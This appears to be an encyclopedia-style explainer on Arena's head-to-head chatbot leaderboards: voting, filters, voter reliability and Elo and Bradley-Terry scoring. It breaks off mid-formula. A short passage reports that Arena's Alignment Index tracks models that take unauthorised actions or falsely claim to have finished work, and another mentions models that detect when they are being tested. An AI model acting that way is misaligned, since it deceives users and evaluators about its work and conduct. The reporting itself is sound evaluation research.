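# Crowdsourced chatbot arenas: ranking AI models by head-to-head votes, the need for many voters, and synthetic substitutes

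## What a chatbot arena is and what it is good for

A chatbot arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. A visitor types a question or request (the prompt), two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical procedure turns many votes into a score for each model. The site publishes the scores as a leaderboard, a table with the highest-scoring model at the top. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, though arenas now also compare models that produce images and video.

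The best-known site of this kind is Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena.

### One battle, from prompt to leaderboard

When a user enters a prompt on Arena, the site picks two models, sends both the prompt and shows their answers without naming the models. For example, a user who asks for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler might get one email that is short and firm, and a longer one that lists a tenant's rights. The site names the models only after she picks one of the emails. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the same sequence. A battle consists of the prompt, the two anonymous answers and the user's vote, if she casts one.

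If she can't decide between the first two emails, she can send a follow-up prompt to the same two models and vote later. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, also describes buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". After she votes, the site draws a new pair of models, even if she stays in the same chat.

The names stay hidden because a voter who knows that an answer comes from a famous company may rate the company instead of the answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. The site also has a side-by-side mode, in which users choose two named models and vote, and a direct mode, in which they talk to one model. Arena keeps the data from both for research. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since March 2026 the site has converted 10% of direct chats into battles between two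 randomly drawn models, and that since 12 May those votes have also counted towards the rankings.

A single vote is weak evidence, since the next visitor might have preferred the other email. Arena therefore pools the votes and fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and calculates the probability that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. It then rescales the strengths to look like chess ratings. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Text Arena, the chat leaderboard of Arena (2026), with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. On the usual chess scale, a seven-point lead means that the leader should win about 51 of every 100 battles that produce a winner. Against the small model Granite 4.1 8B, which had 1,305 points, the leader should win about 78. The ranks alone don't show that neighbours at the top of the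 table are close to interchangeable for a typical voter.

Arena runs separate leaderboards for web development, search, documents, images and video, and it divides Text Arena by subject. In the software and IT services category, Arena (2026) showed the same model in first place on the same day, but with a lead of one point.

### Fixed or fresh questions, right answers or preferences

Tests of AI models, known as benchmarks, usually consist of sample prompts and their correct answers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed in advance or arrive fresh, and by whether their scores rest on known right answers or on human preference. Arenas use fresh questions and human preference, while a typical benchmark uses fixed questions and known answers.

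| | Known right answers | Human preference, or an approximation of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | MMLU (multiple-choice questions), GSM-8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming tasks with automatic checks) | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| **Fresh questions** | Weekly programming contests such as Codeforces, new annual exams | Chatbot Arena |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use no human voters. They give every model the same fixed list of open-ended questions, and a strong language model (GPT-4, when Chiang and colleagues wrote) assesses the answers. A language model that decides which of two answers is better is called a model judge. It is cheap and fast, and it can make as many comparisons as its operator will pay for. It also agrees with people fairly often. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a sample of Arena battles, its choice matched the human voter's in about 76% of them.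 That rate makes replacing the voters tempting, but the disagreements are common enough that anyone who does so has to check the result.

The exam-like benchmarks in the top left corner were still the most common when the paper appeared, partly because they are inexpensive and reproducible, as Chiang and colleagues concede. A laboratory can rerun MMLU with the same questions whenever it likes. An arena can't be repeated exactly, because nobody can bring back the same crowd to ask the same questions in the same mood.

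### The case for votes

One advantage of an arena is that it can test work that has no answer key. Much of what people ask of chatbots is like this, including an email to a landlord, a poem, a travel plan or a gentler version of a harsh paragraph. Chiang and colleagues argue that exam questions cannot capture this open-ended use, and that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or impossible to establish. Voters can still settle such cases by saying which answer they prefer, because that only requires having read both.

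Fresh prompts address contamination, another weakness of exams. Once a benchmark's questions circulate on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. Arena sets no questions of its own, so developers cannot collect future prompts in advance. More recently, the company has claimed that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report. Arena has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the alternative.

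This protection is limited because developers who cannot memorise the prompts can still study what Arena's voters like and train their models to match. Arena's *How It Works* tells users that the company shares some of their feedback with model developers.

Voting is also easier for people than grading. If a thousand strangers grade emails out of ten, one person's 7 is another's 9, and it is difficult to hold them all to the same criteria. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison for this reason. However, a vote doesn't record how strong a preference is, so a visitor who barely preferred the shorter email counts the same as one who found the longer email useless.

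A new model can join at any time. It enters the pool, is compared with models that already have scores, and collects votes until its score settles. Arena added at least one model to a leaderboard on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026. Text Arena still scores LLaMA 13B, from early 2023, on the same scale as Gemini 4, and lists it 426th out of 427. Their scores can be compared even if the two never faced each other in a battle, because chains of shared opponents connect them.

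### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which answer one visitor preferred after reading two, perhaps quickly. If one answer gives the wrong date for a treaty and the visitor does not look it up, the mistake does not count against the model. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck a sample of battles with a search engine, some of the disagreement between the students and the original voters came from factual errors the voters had overlooked. Each recheck took three to five minutes, which is a lot to ask of somebody using a free website. The Next Web (2026) reports that other academic work has raised the same concern, that voting can favour superficially appealing answers over technically correct ones.

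Safety is missing as well. Chiang and colleagues write that their study concentrates on helpfulness and overlooks safety, and they call for a parallel way to evaluate it. Votes are a poor measure of safety because a person who asks for something dangerous may well vote for the model that supplies it over the one that declines.

Arena's rankings also depend on who votes. The founding paper says its users are likely to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and warns that prompts typed into a chat window may not resemble specialised or commercial use. A hospital that needs discharge letters summarised learns only a little from the overall ranking. A high rank also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a given job, because the scores only compare models with each other.

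Arena has started to measure some of this by other means. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer, multi-step tasks using behavioural signals such as file downloads, retries and signs of user disapproval. Another signal is whether a computer command failed because of the model's own mistake, and Arena now relies on a model judge to decide this. On 8 October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", where a model claims to have finished work that it has not done.

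The early results differ noticeably from the votes. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary alignment ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. On Text Arena six weeks later, Opus 5.5 was fifth and no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen, although Arena had added GPT-6 Astra in September. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the lists of models differ, but it would still be a mistake to treat popularity with voters as a sign of reliable behaviour.

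### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena began at LMSYS, a research collective that also produced the Vicuna language model. In September 2024 it moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. In April 2025 the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., as McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company raised $100 million the following month.

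According to dated posts on its company blog, Arena launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025 and announced a further $150 million in funding on 6 January 2026, at a valuation that Reuters put at $1.7 billion. On 28 January it dropped the "LM" from its name and became Arena, explaining that the platform had outgrown language models. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round co-led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). These two rounds and the one before them add up to $450 million.

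Revenue also grew quickly. The company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* in June 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $100 million, up from $30 million at the time of the January funding. An annualised figure scales revenue from a shorter recent period up to a full year, so Arena had not yet earned $100 million in any twelve months. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adds that this income does not recur automatically, because customers pay for the evaluations they use and can stop.

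Arena is free for visitors. Its customers are businesses, developers and AI laboratories, so some of the companies it ranks also fund it. TechCrunch raised this problem in an article titled *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Industry backed the project before it became a company, and the 2024 paper acknowledges support from Google, Microsoft and IBM, among others.

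In May 2025 LMArena promised to always remain neutral and open. Outsiders can only partly check this, because it publishes its method but only some of its voting data. Selling evaluations does not change votes already cast. However, laboratories also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and had tested more than 300 by April 2025. This private testing can distort a ranking even if every vote is honest.

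Arena's size is harder to state than its funding, because its published totals count different things.

| Date | Published figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 240,000 votes | All votes since the opening, from about 90,000 users | Chiang and colleagues |
| April 2025 | More than 3 million votes | Community votes over the platform's first two years | Arena |
| January 2026 | More than 5 million users and 60 million conversations | One month's activity | Arena |
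| June 2026 | More than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations | The whole platform since the opening | Angelopoulos |
| June 2026 | More than 10 million visitors | One month's activity | Angelopoulos |
| 22 November 2026 | 9,241,799 votes, 427 models | Text Arena only | Arena |
| 22 November 2026 | 3,086,586 votes, 427 models | The software and IT category of Text Arena | Arena |

The 82 million votes cover the entire platform, including its separate leaderboards for images, video, code and search, while the 9 million cover only the Text Arena. The larger number may also include side-by-side votes that no ranking uses. Constantin gives a total of more than 10 million comparisons for June 2026, which is much closer to the Text Arena count than to the company's platform-wide figure. In October, IT之家 repeated a claim of "tens of millions" of visitors a month, well above the "10M+" of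 June.

Not every conversation or battle produces a vote. By April 2025 the site had served tens of millions of battles but collected just over 3 million votes, so most battles had ended without one.

The Text Arena count is the right one for judging how reliable the chat ranking is. Each vote involves two models, so 9.2 million votes across 427 models average about 43,000 per model, up from about 8,000 in January 2024.

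## Collecting votes: prompts, pairings and filters

Before computing scores, an arena's operator has to decide who writes the prompts, which buttons appear under the answers, which models to compare and which votes to discard. Arena has changed several of these rules since 2023, and smaller arenas have often chosen different ones.

### Free or preset prompts

Arena gives visitors an empty text box in which to write their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues wanted varied prompts, and they expected people to be more willing to take part if they got free answers to their own questions. Visitors also know what they wanted from their prompts, which helps them judge the answers.

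The prompts in the first 243,329 conversations, up to January 2024, were varied. The researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped prompts with similar numbers into 600 topic clusters. These included poetry, coding and medical questions, and the largest contained only about 1% of the prompts. Languages were less balanced, with 77% of the conversations in English. LMArena (2025) analysed newer data in mid-2025 and found that English made up slightly more than half.

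Some prompts separate models much better than others. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of an older GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. An arena full of movie questions would need far more votes to separate these two models than one full of Python game prompts.

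Users also repeat their own prompts and each other's. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day, and fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. About 2.1% were a version of "hi". Other repeated prompts were well-known trick questions that users like to try on new models, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Many repeats came from one person putting the same question to several pairs of models on the same day.

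Under rules it tightened in July 2025, Arena counts only a limited number of battles with the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This may have little effect on the ranking. *What's up with Llama 3?* (LMSYS, 2024) found that about 9% of the prompts in Llama 3's battles with other top models were duplicates, and that leaving them out did not significantly change the model's win rate.

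A fixed pool of prompts avoids much of this. TTS Arena, which compares synthetic voices, lets visitors type their own lines, but according to TTS Arena's *Voting*, votes count towards the public ratings only if the line came unaltered from the site's pool. Voters therefore can't raise a favourite model's rating by writing prompts that suit it. However, developers can prepare for a pool they know, and voters have to judge answers to questions they never asked.

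*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model and asked people to compare the results. Visitors could write their own question or draw one from a bank, which consisted mostly of real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The bank helps at a conference, where somebody may be willing to vote but have nothing to ask.

### One question or a conversation

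In the 2024 data, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on two answers to a single prompt. These votes are easy to interpret because both models had the same task. A longer chat can test whether a model remembers earlier details or accepts a correction, but the two conversations diverge, and the user's second message may respond to a mistake that only one model made.

LMArena introduced a partial remedy with its new interface in May 2025. Both models in the next battle receive the winning answer as shared history. If the user voted for a tie or rejected both answers, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side.

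Later votes in a session partly measure how well a model continues a conversation that a different model began. LMArena compared scores from first votes alone with scores from all votes, and found that the later votes lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On the second vote, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash fell much less if the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. Arena counts all votes. An operator could count only first votes, but would lose about 30% of the data.

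### Four buttons

Arena's voters can choose the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". TTS Arena allows neither ties nor skips, so every vote has a winner, even if the voter heard no difference.

Ties are common and hard to interpret. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena battles in which roughly 30–40% of the battles were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. To test this, the researchers predicted each battle in order from the ratings so far. When they stopped updating the ratings after draws, the predictions became 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not help.

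The prompts explain some of the ties. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity, and ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will probably tie.

A "both are bad" vote records that even the better answer wasn't good enough, which a choice between the two can't show. But people's idea of good enough changes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years for a direct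 comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain the rise.

The choices between answers were steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is reassuring for a ranking, which depends on those choices, but "both are bad" rates from different years are still hard to compare. In AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a talk on Arena's data, Peter Gostev reports that the rate in battles between top-25 models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 9%. If voters kept getting pickier after August 2024, the models improved by more than this drop suggests.

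The "both are bad" button also has little effect on a ranking if the scoring method doesn't distinguish it from a tie. Huang and colleagues count either vote as half a win for each model. NVIDIA describes an arena with a finer scale, where annotators can strongly prefer an answer, merely prefer it, call a tie, reject both or skip. This scale records how strong a preference is, but brings back some of the inconsistency of grading.

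### Hidden names, unsafe requests and stray votes

To keep votes anonymous, Chatbot Arena in 2024 searched conversations for the names of models and companies and discarded any that contained one. This simple filter also discarded harmless questions, such as one about the history of OpenAI. Since July 2025, Arena has used a language model to find chats in which the user tries to learn a model's identity, for example by asking its name. These chats account for less than 4% of votes. Neither method detects a voter who recognises a model only by its writing habits, because nothing in the prompt reveals it.

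The site also ran requests through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged 3% of them as unsafe. Moderation limits misuse of a free service and helps keep harmful material out of published data. But it can wrongly flag harmless crime fiction or a frank medical question, and an arena that drops flagged chats has less evidence of how models handle dangerous requests.

Other filters deal with people using the wrong part of the site. In September 2025 Arena began removing image requests from its text rankings, since a text model cannot fulfil them. In January 2026 it rebuilt its data pipeline to apply filters more consistently. The rankings barely changed, although Arena warned that scores based on few votes could shift more.

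Arena also changed who may vote on videos. Members of its Discord community could previously judge videos that other people had requested, so one expensive pair of clips could yield several votes. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. Arena gets fewer votes per pair, but they come from the person who knows what the video was supposed to show.

### Which models enter, and which ones meet

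Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy it last updated on 30 April 2026, contains the main rules for models.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Listing | The public must be able to use the model, through downloadable weights, a programming interface (API) or a service such as ChatGPT. A model in early release on Arena also qualifies if its developer publicly commits to a general release within two weeks of the score. |
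| Votes before listing | Enough for the rating to stabilise, and at least 1,000 |
| Pairing | Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. |
| Frequency | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. |
| Retirement | Arena may retire a model if the public can no longer use it, if a newer version exists, or if several developers offer cheaper models with better overall scores. |

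Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can pause or stop the test, and Arena publishes the score at the end, so a developer can't hide a disappointing result. Developers of unreleased models, however, see their results privately and can withdraw a model before it has enough votes. If a developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The 20% rule limits this private testing only loosely, since it would allow up to 80% of battles to include an unreleased model.

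LMArena says it shows the best and newest models more often because visitors want to use them and new models need votes quickly. The other models therefore collect votes more slowly and have less certain scores. LMArena corrects for unequal exposure by reweighting the battles. Retiring a model leaves more votes for models that people might still choose, but the retired model's score is then based on old prompts and old opponents.

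Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers its agent mode, has stricter rules about which models can be listed. They must be "first-party foundation models" that are available worldwide, which would rule out a service built on another company's model.

### Do voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues used graduate students as experts to recheck votes. The students judged 160 randomly selected battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13b-chat or GPT-3.5-Turbo, without knowing which model wrote which answer. GPT-4 judged the same battles. The table gives the share of battles in which each pair of judges agreed.

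| Judges compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Crowd and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |

The experts disagreed with each other in 10–20% of battles, often because the prompt had no single right answer. No voter could have matched both of them every time, so agreement of 73–83% is respectable. The crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b, the crowd in 81.2% of battles and the experts in 89.4% and 86.9%. Careless votes tend to narrow the gap between two models in this way, by pulling the win rate towards 50%, but they don't reverse the order. A bias that most voters share, such as a liking for long answers, could reverse it.

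The agreement rates are less impressive given how lopsided the battles were. If a voter and an expert picked GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% and 89.4% of the time without reading anything, they would still agree in about 75% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), slightly more than the 72.8% in the table. This comparison is rough because ties lower the agreement expected by chance. The crowd did better in the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, agreeing with the second expert 83.1% of the time, compared with about 71% expected by the same calculation.

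The test also involved only three models, with GPT-4-Turbo in every battle and well ahead in both pairings. It is harder to pick a winner among today's leading models, which are much closer in quality. A graduate student with a search engine can catch a wrong date but may miss a flaw in a contract or a treatment plan.

### Stronger models and harder prompts

Later studies repeated the exercise in more demanding settings. *BigCodeArena* (2025), where users run the programs that models write, had two programmers with more than five years' experience rejudge 470 conversations. They agreed with the original voters in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases and with each other in 83.2%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 and 0.72 between voters and experts and 0.67 between the experts. These results are better evidence than the 2024 percentages,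 and they suggest that the voters were about as reliable as a second expert.

Voters also judge well when quality is visible. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), people compared animations of moving figures made by OpenAI's o3 and two other models. The voters agreed with experts in 84.3–88.7% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in about 95%.

Experts agreed with users less often on answers based on web searches. *Search Arena* (2025) had three experts rejudge 100 samples, and they matched the users in 68% of cases without ties, where guessing would give 50%. The gap may arise because a reader can run a program or watch an animation in seconds but may need to open several sources to check whether an answer is accurate. The studies used different tasks and experts, so comparing them can't confirm this.

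Scientific questions fall somewhere in between. Three researchers from *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, reviewed 133 votes from the research community and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% defensible but ambiguous and 9.0% wrong. This test is less strict than the others because a reviewer only has to accept a vote, not arrive at it independently.

Arena has concentrated on finding harder prompts. In 2024 it created a "hard prompts" category. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) sets out the seven criteria, which include specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. About a third of all prompts qualified. Arena Expert, added in November 2025, selects for depth of reasoning and specificity, and only 5.5% of prompts qualify.

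Expert prompts can separate models that score about the same on general prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465, while on expert prompts Opus led by 1,545 to 1,440. On the chess scale, Opus would therefore win about 49% of general battles and about 65% of expert ones, excluding ties. LMArena describes the category as prompts from expert users, but it selects them by what the prompt looks like, and an amateur can paste in a specialist's question. A larger gap between models also doesn't prove that voters chose the right one. Testing that would require having specialists in each field judge the expert battles, the way the 2024 study used graduate students.

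### Finding abnormal voters

Some users vote without reading the responses, or enter "hi" repeatedly as a prompt. Chiang and colleagues proposed a statistical test that compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models.

If the second of two models won 20 of its 99 earlier battles against the first, the test gives a new user's vote for the second model a p-value of (1 + 20) / (1 + 99) = 0.21. A low p-value marks a vote that would be surprising from an ordinary user, and 0.21 is not very low. The test adds up −2 ln(p) over all of the user's votes. Ten votes like this one total 31.2, below the alarm threshold of 35.0 for ten votes, but twenty total 62.4, just above the threshold of 60.4 for twenty. The researchers check each user at five random points among the first 100 votes, so that a cheat can't behave well just before a check.

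When votes have only two possible values, the formula always gives a vote for the first model a p-value of 1, however unusual that vote is. The test can therefore detect only unusual votes for the second model.

To measure the test's accuracy, the researchers hand-picked 25 abnormal users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and randomly sampled 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 14 users, 13 of them abnormal, and missed the other 12 abnormal users. The paper calls the method effective and cites a rate of about 90%, but this is the share of flagged users who were abnormal, and it doesn't account for those the test missed. Most of the missed users behaved abnormally only some of the time.

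In September 2025 Arena added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Smaller arenas may have too few earlier votes on each pair to detect such patterns, but they can check attention directly. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the user had enough time to read both answers, and excluded browsers that mostly failed this check. After these and other filters, they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes in the first round. They also mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102. This shows that they were paying attention, but spotting an off-topic answer is much easier than choosing between two good ones.

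## Turning votes into scores and ranks

The simplest way to rank models is by the share of battles each has won, but this ignores the strength of their opponents. Suppose model A won 60 of 100 battles, all against B, a good model, while model D won 65 of 100, all against C, a poor one. D ranks above A, but this may be only because its opponent was weaker.

Arenas routinely create such imbalances. Chiang and colleagues drew pairs of similar strength more often than others, because those are the hardest to put in order, so the best models fought many of their battles against each other. The number of battles per model varies too. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) analysed 244,978 early Arena battles, in which each of the 57 models had between 954 and 30,416. The order by win rate and the order by Bradley-Terry strength had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means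 the same order and −1 the reverse. In a second dataset, where all models had about the same number of battles, the correlation was 0.98.

### Elo: a correction after every vote

Arena first scored its models with the Elo rating, a method from chess. Before a game, the two ratings give each player an expected score E:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After the game, each rating moves towards the result:

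new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. The step size K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K = 32, a model rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.76 against a model rated 1,000. It gains 7.7 points if it wins and drops 24.3 if it loses, because a loss is less expected. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

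The order of the votes affects the final scores. Suppose two models start at 1,000 and each beats the other once. The first result puts the winner on 1,016 and the loser on 984. The second result is a small upset, worth 17.5 points instead of 16, so the model that won last finishes about 3 points ahead. A lucky streak just before publication can give a model a larger advantage.

Giving recent games more influence is useful in chess because players can improve. For players with long records, whose level has settled, the US Chess Federation uses a smaller K, so each game changes their rating less. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve over time, so there is no reason to give later votes more influence.

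Arena's researchers tried to find a K that kept ratings stable but still let new models climb quickly. They ended up shuffling the votes into 1,000 orders and combining the resulting Elo ratings. This steadied the ratings, but the confidence intervals from the same shuffles were too wide. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all votes at once and ignores their order. They argued that an arena doesn't need a method that updates players separately around the world, because it has the full history of battles in one place. They also argued that most models don't change. The switch barely changed the average ratings or the order of the models.

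Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so one name may refer to different versions. Arena had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version had 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. The researchers could not tell whether users preferred the older version or whether the users and opponents had changed since it was retired, so they brought it back to collect new votes. After about 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well.

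Elo-style updates still suit contests where the players change. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil treat the two methods as versions of the same regression, with Bradley-Terry fitted to all the data and Elo adjusted after each vote. The Elo version never converges, which they call both its benefit and its drawback. They used it for RedTeam Arena, which ranks human players alongside models.

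### Bradley-Terry: one fit to all the votes

If the Bradley-Terry model gives A and B the strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, or wins per loss. The odds that A beats B are e^(a − b), so the gap a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds. If A wins 60 battles for every 40 it loses, its odds are 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

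With hundreds of models, no set of strengths will match every pair's record exactly. The method therefore looks for the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible. If p is the predicted chance that the first model of a pair beats the second, and it won w battles and lost l, the probability of those votes is p^w × (1 − p)^l. Multiplying these terms for all pairs gives the likelihood. In practice, software maximises its logarithm, which is a sum:

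log-likelihood = sum over all pairs of [w × ln p + l × ln(1 − p)]

At the maximum, the slope of this sum with respect to each model's strength is zero. That slope is the model's actual wins minus its predicted wins, so the best strengths predict the right number of wins for every model. This corrects for who played whom, because a model needs a higher strength to explain 60 wins against strong opponents than 60 wins against weak ones.

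Any statistics package can do the fit as a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote becomes a row of data with one column per model, containing +1 for one of the two models in the battle, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if the model marked +1 won and 0 if it lost. Each model's coefficient is its strength.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A never meets C. A's predicted wins must equal its 60 actual wins, so P(A beats B) is 0.6 and the score gap a − b is ln 1.5. C won 40 of its 100 battles, so b − c is also ln 1.5. These gaps also fit B's record of 100 wins in 200 battles. The gap between A and C is therefore 2 × ln 1.5 = ln 2.25, which gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, so A should win 69% of the time. Model D, which beat C in 65 of 100 battles, is therefore weaker than A despite its higher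 win rate.

Arena converts strengths to the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a strength gap of ln 10, so one unit of strength equals 400 / ln 10, or 173.7 points. A leads B by about 70 points and C by about 140. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, but this matches the chess scale only if the strengths are base-10 logarithms. Multiplying natural-logarithm strengths by 400 would turn A's 70-point lead over B into 162 points.

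The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the predictions. Arena has fixed it by assigning 1,114 points to one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

### When one number is not enough

No voter compared A with C, so the 69% prediction depends on the assumption that a single strength describes each model against every opponent. Without that assumption, the gap between A and B can't be added to the gap between B and C.

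Large arenas rely heavily on such chains. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed Arena data up to September 2024, which covered 129 models. Only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had met. Arena also keeps battles with retired models in its calculation, because they help to place the models still listed.

The assumption fails if preferences run in a circle. Suppose a third of users ask for code and rank the models A, B, C from best to worst. Another third ask for poems and rank them B, C, A, and the rest ask for translations and rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of battles, even though every user is consistent. If all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three models equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair. If A and C never meet, it predicts that A would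 beat C 80% of the time instead of the true 33%, and no one could detect the error from the votes alone.

Strong circles don't seem to be common. Daynauth and colleagues tested both of their datasets for inconsistent preferences and found none that were statistically significant. A more common problem is that a model's strength varies by subject. Separate leaderboards for coding or writing help, because each model then needs only one strength per subject.

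### Correcting for uneven pairings

How often each pair meets can decide the ranking when the Bradley-Terry model describes preferences imperfectly. It would matter little if the fit were perfect. In the circular example, suppose A meets B 100 times, B meets C 100 times and C meets A 800 times. C's wins over A dominate the fit, which puts C 98 points above A, with B halfway between them. A different schedule could put A or B first.

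Inverse weighting removes this effect by dividing each vote's contribution to the fit by its pair's share of all battles. The A–C pair has 80% of the battles, so each of its votes gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Each vote on the other two pairs gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. Each pair then has a total weight of 1,000, and the three models tie again. The result estimates the ranking the arena would have produced if all pairs had met equally often.

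According to Arena's policy, the scores remain unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. Weighting can correct for how often pairs meet, but it can't supply votes for pairs that never met or make old prompts resemble new ones. It also gives each vote a large weight when a pair has only a few, so chance results have more influence. When Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, the confidence intervals widened and more models tied.

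### How certain the scores are

A confidence interval is the range of scores compatible with the votes at a stated level of certainty, usually 95%. In the three-model example, A's lead over B after 100 battles is about 70 points, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 140. The comparison between A and C combines the uncertainty of the A-B and B-C comparisons, so A's predicted win rate of 69% has a 95% interval of 56% to 80%.

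The bootstrap is one way to calculate an interval for each AI model's score. The computer draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates every AI model's score. After many rounds, the middle 95% of an AI model's scores give its interval. The method is simple but slow, because every round recalculates all the scores.

The "sandwich" formula needs only one fit. The textbook formula for uncertainty looks at how quickly the likelihood falls as the strengths move away from their best values. A sharp fall means that the votes determine the strengths precisely. If H is the matrix that measures this sharpness, the textbook estimate of the uncertainty is H⁻¹, which is correct only if the Bradley-Terry model is true. The sandwich formula adds a matrix S, which measures how much the votes actually scatter around the predictions:

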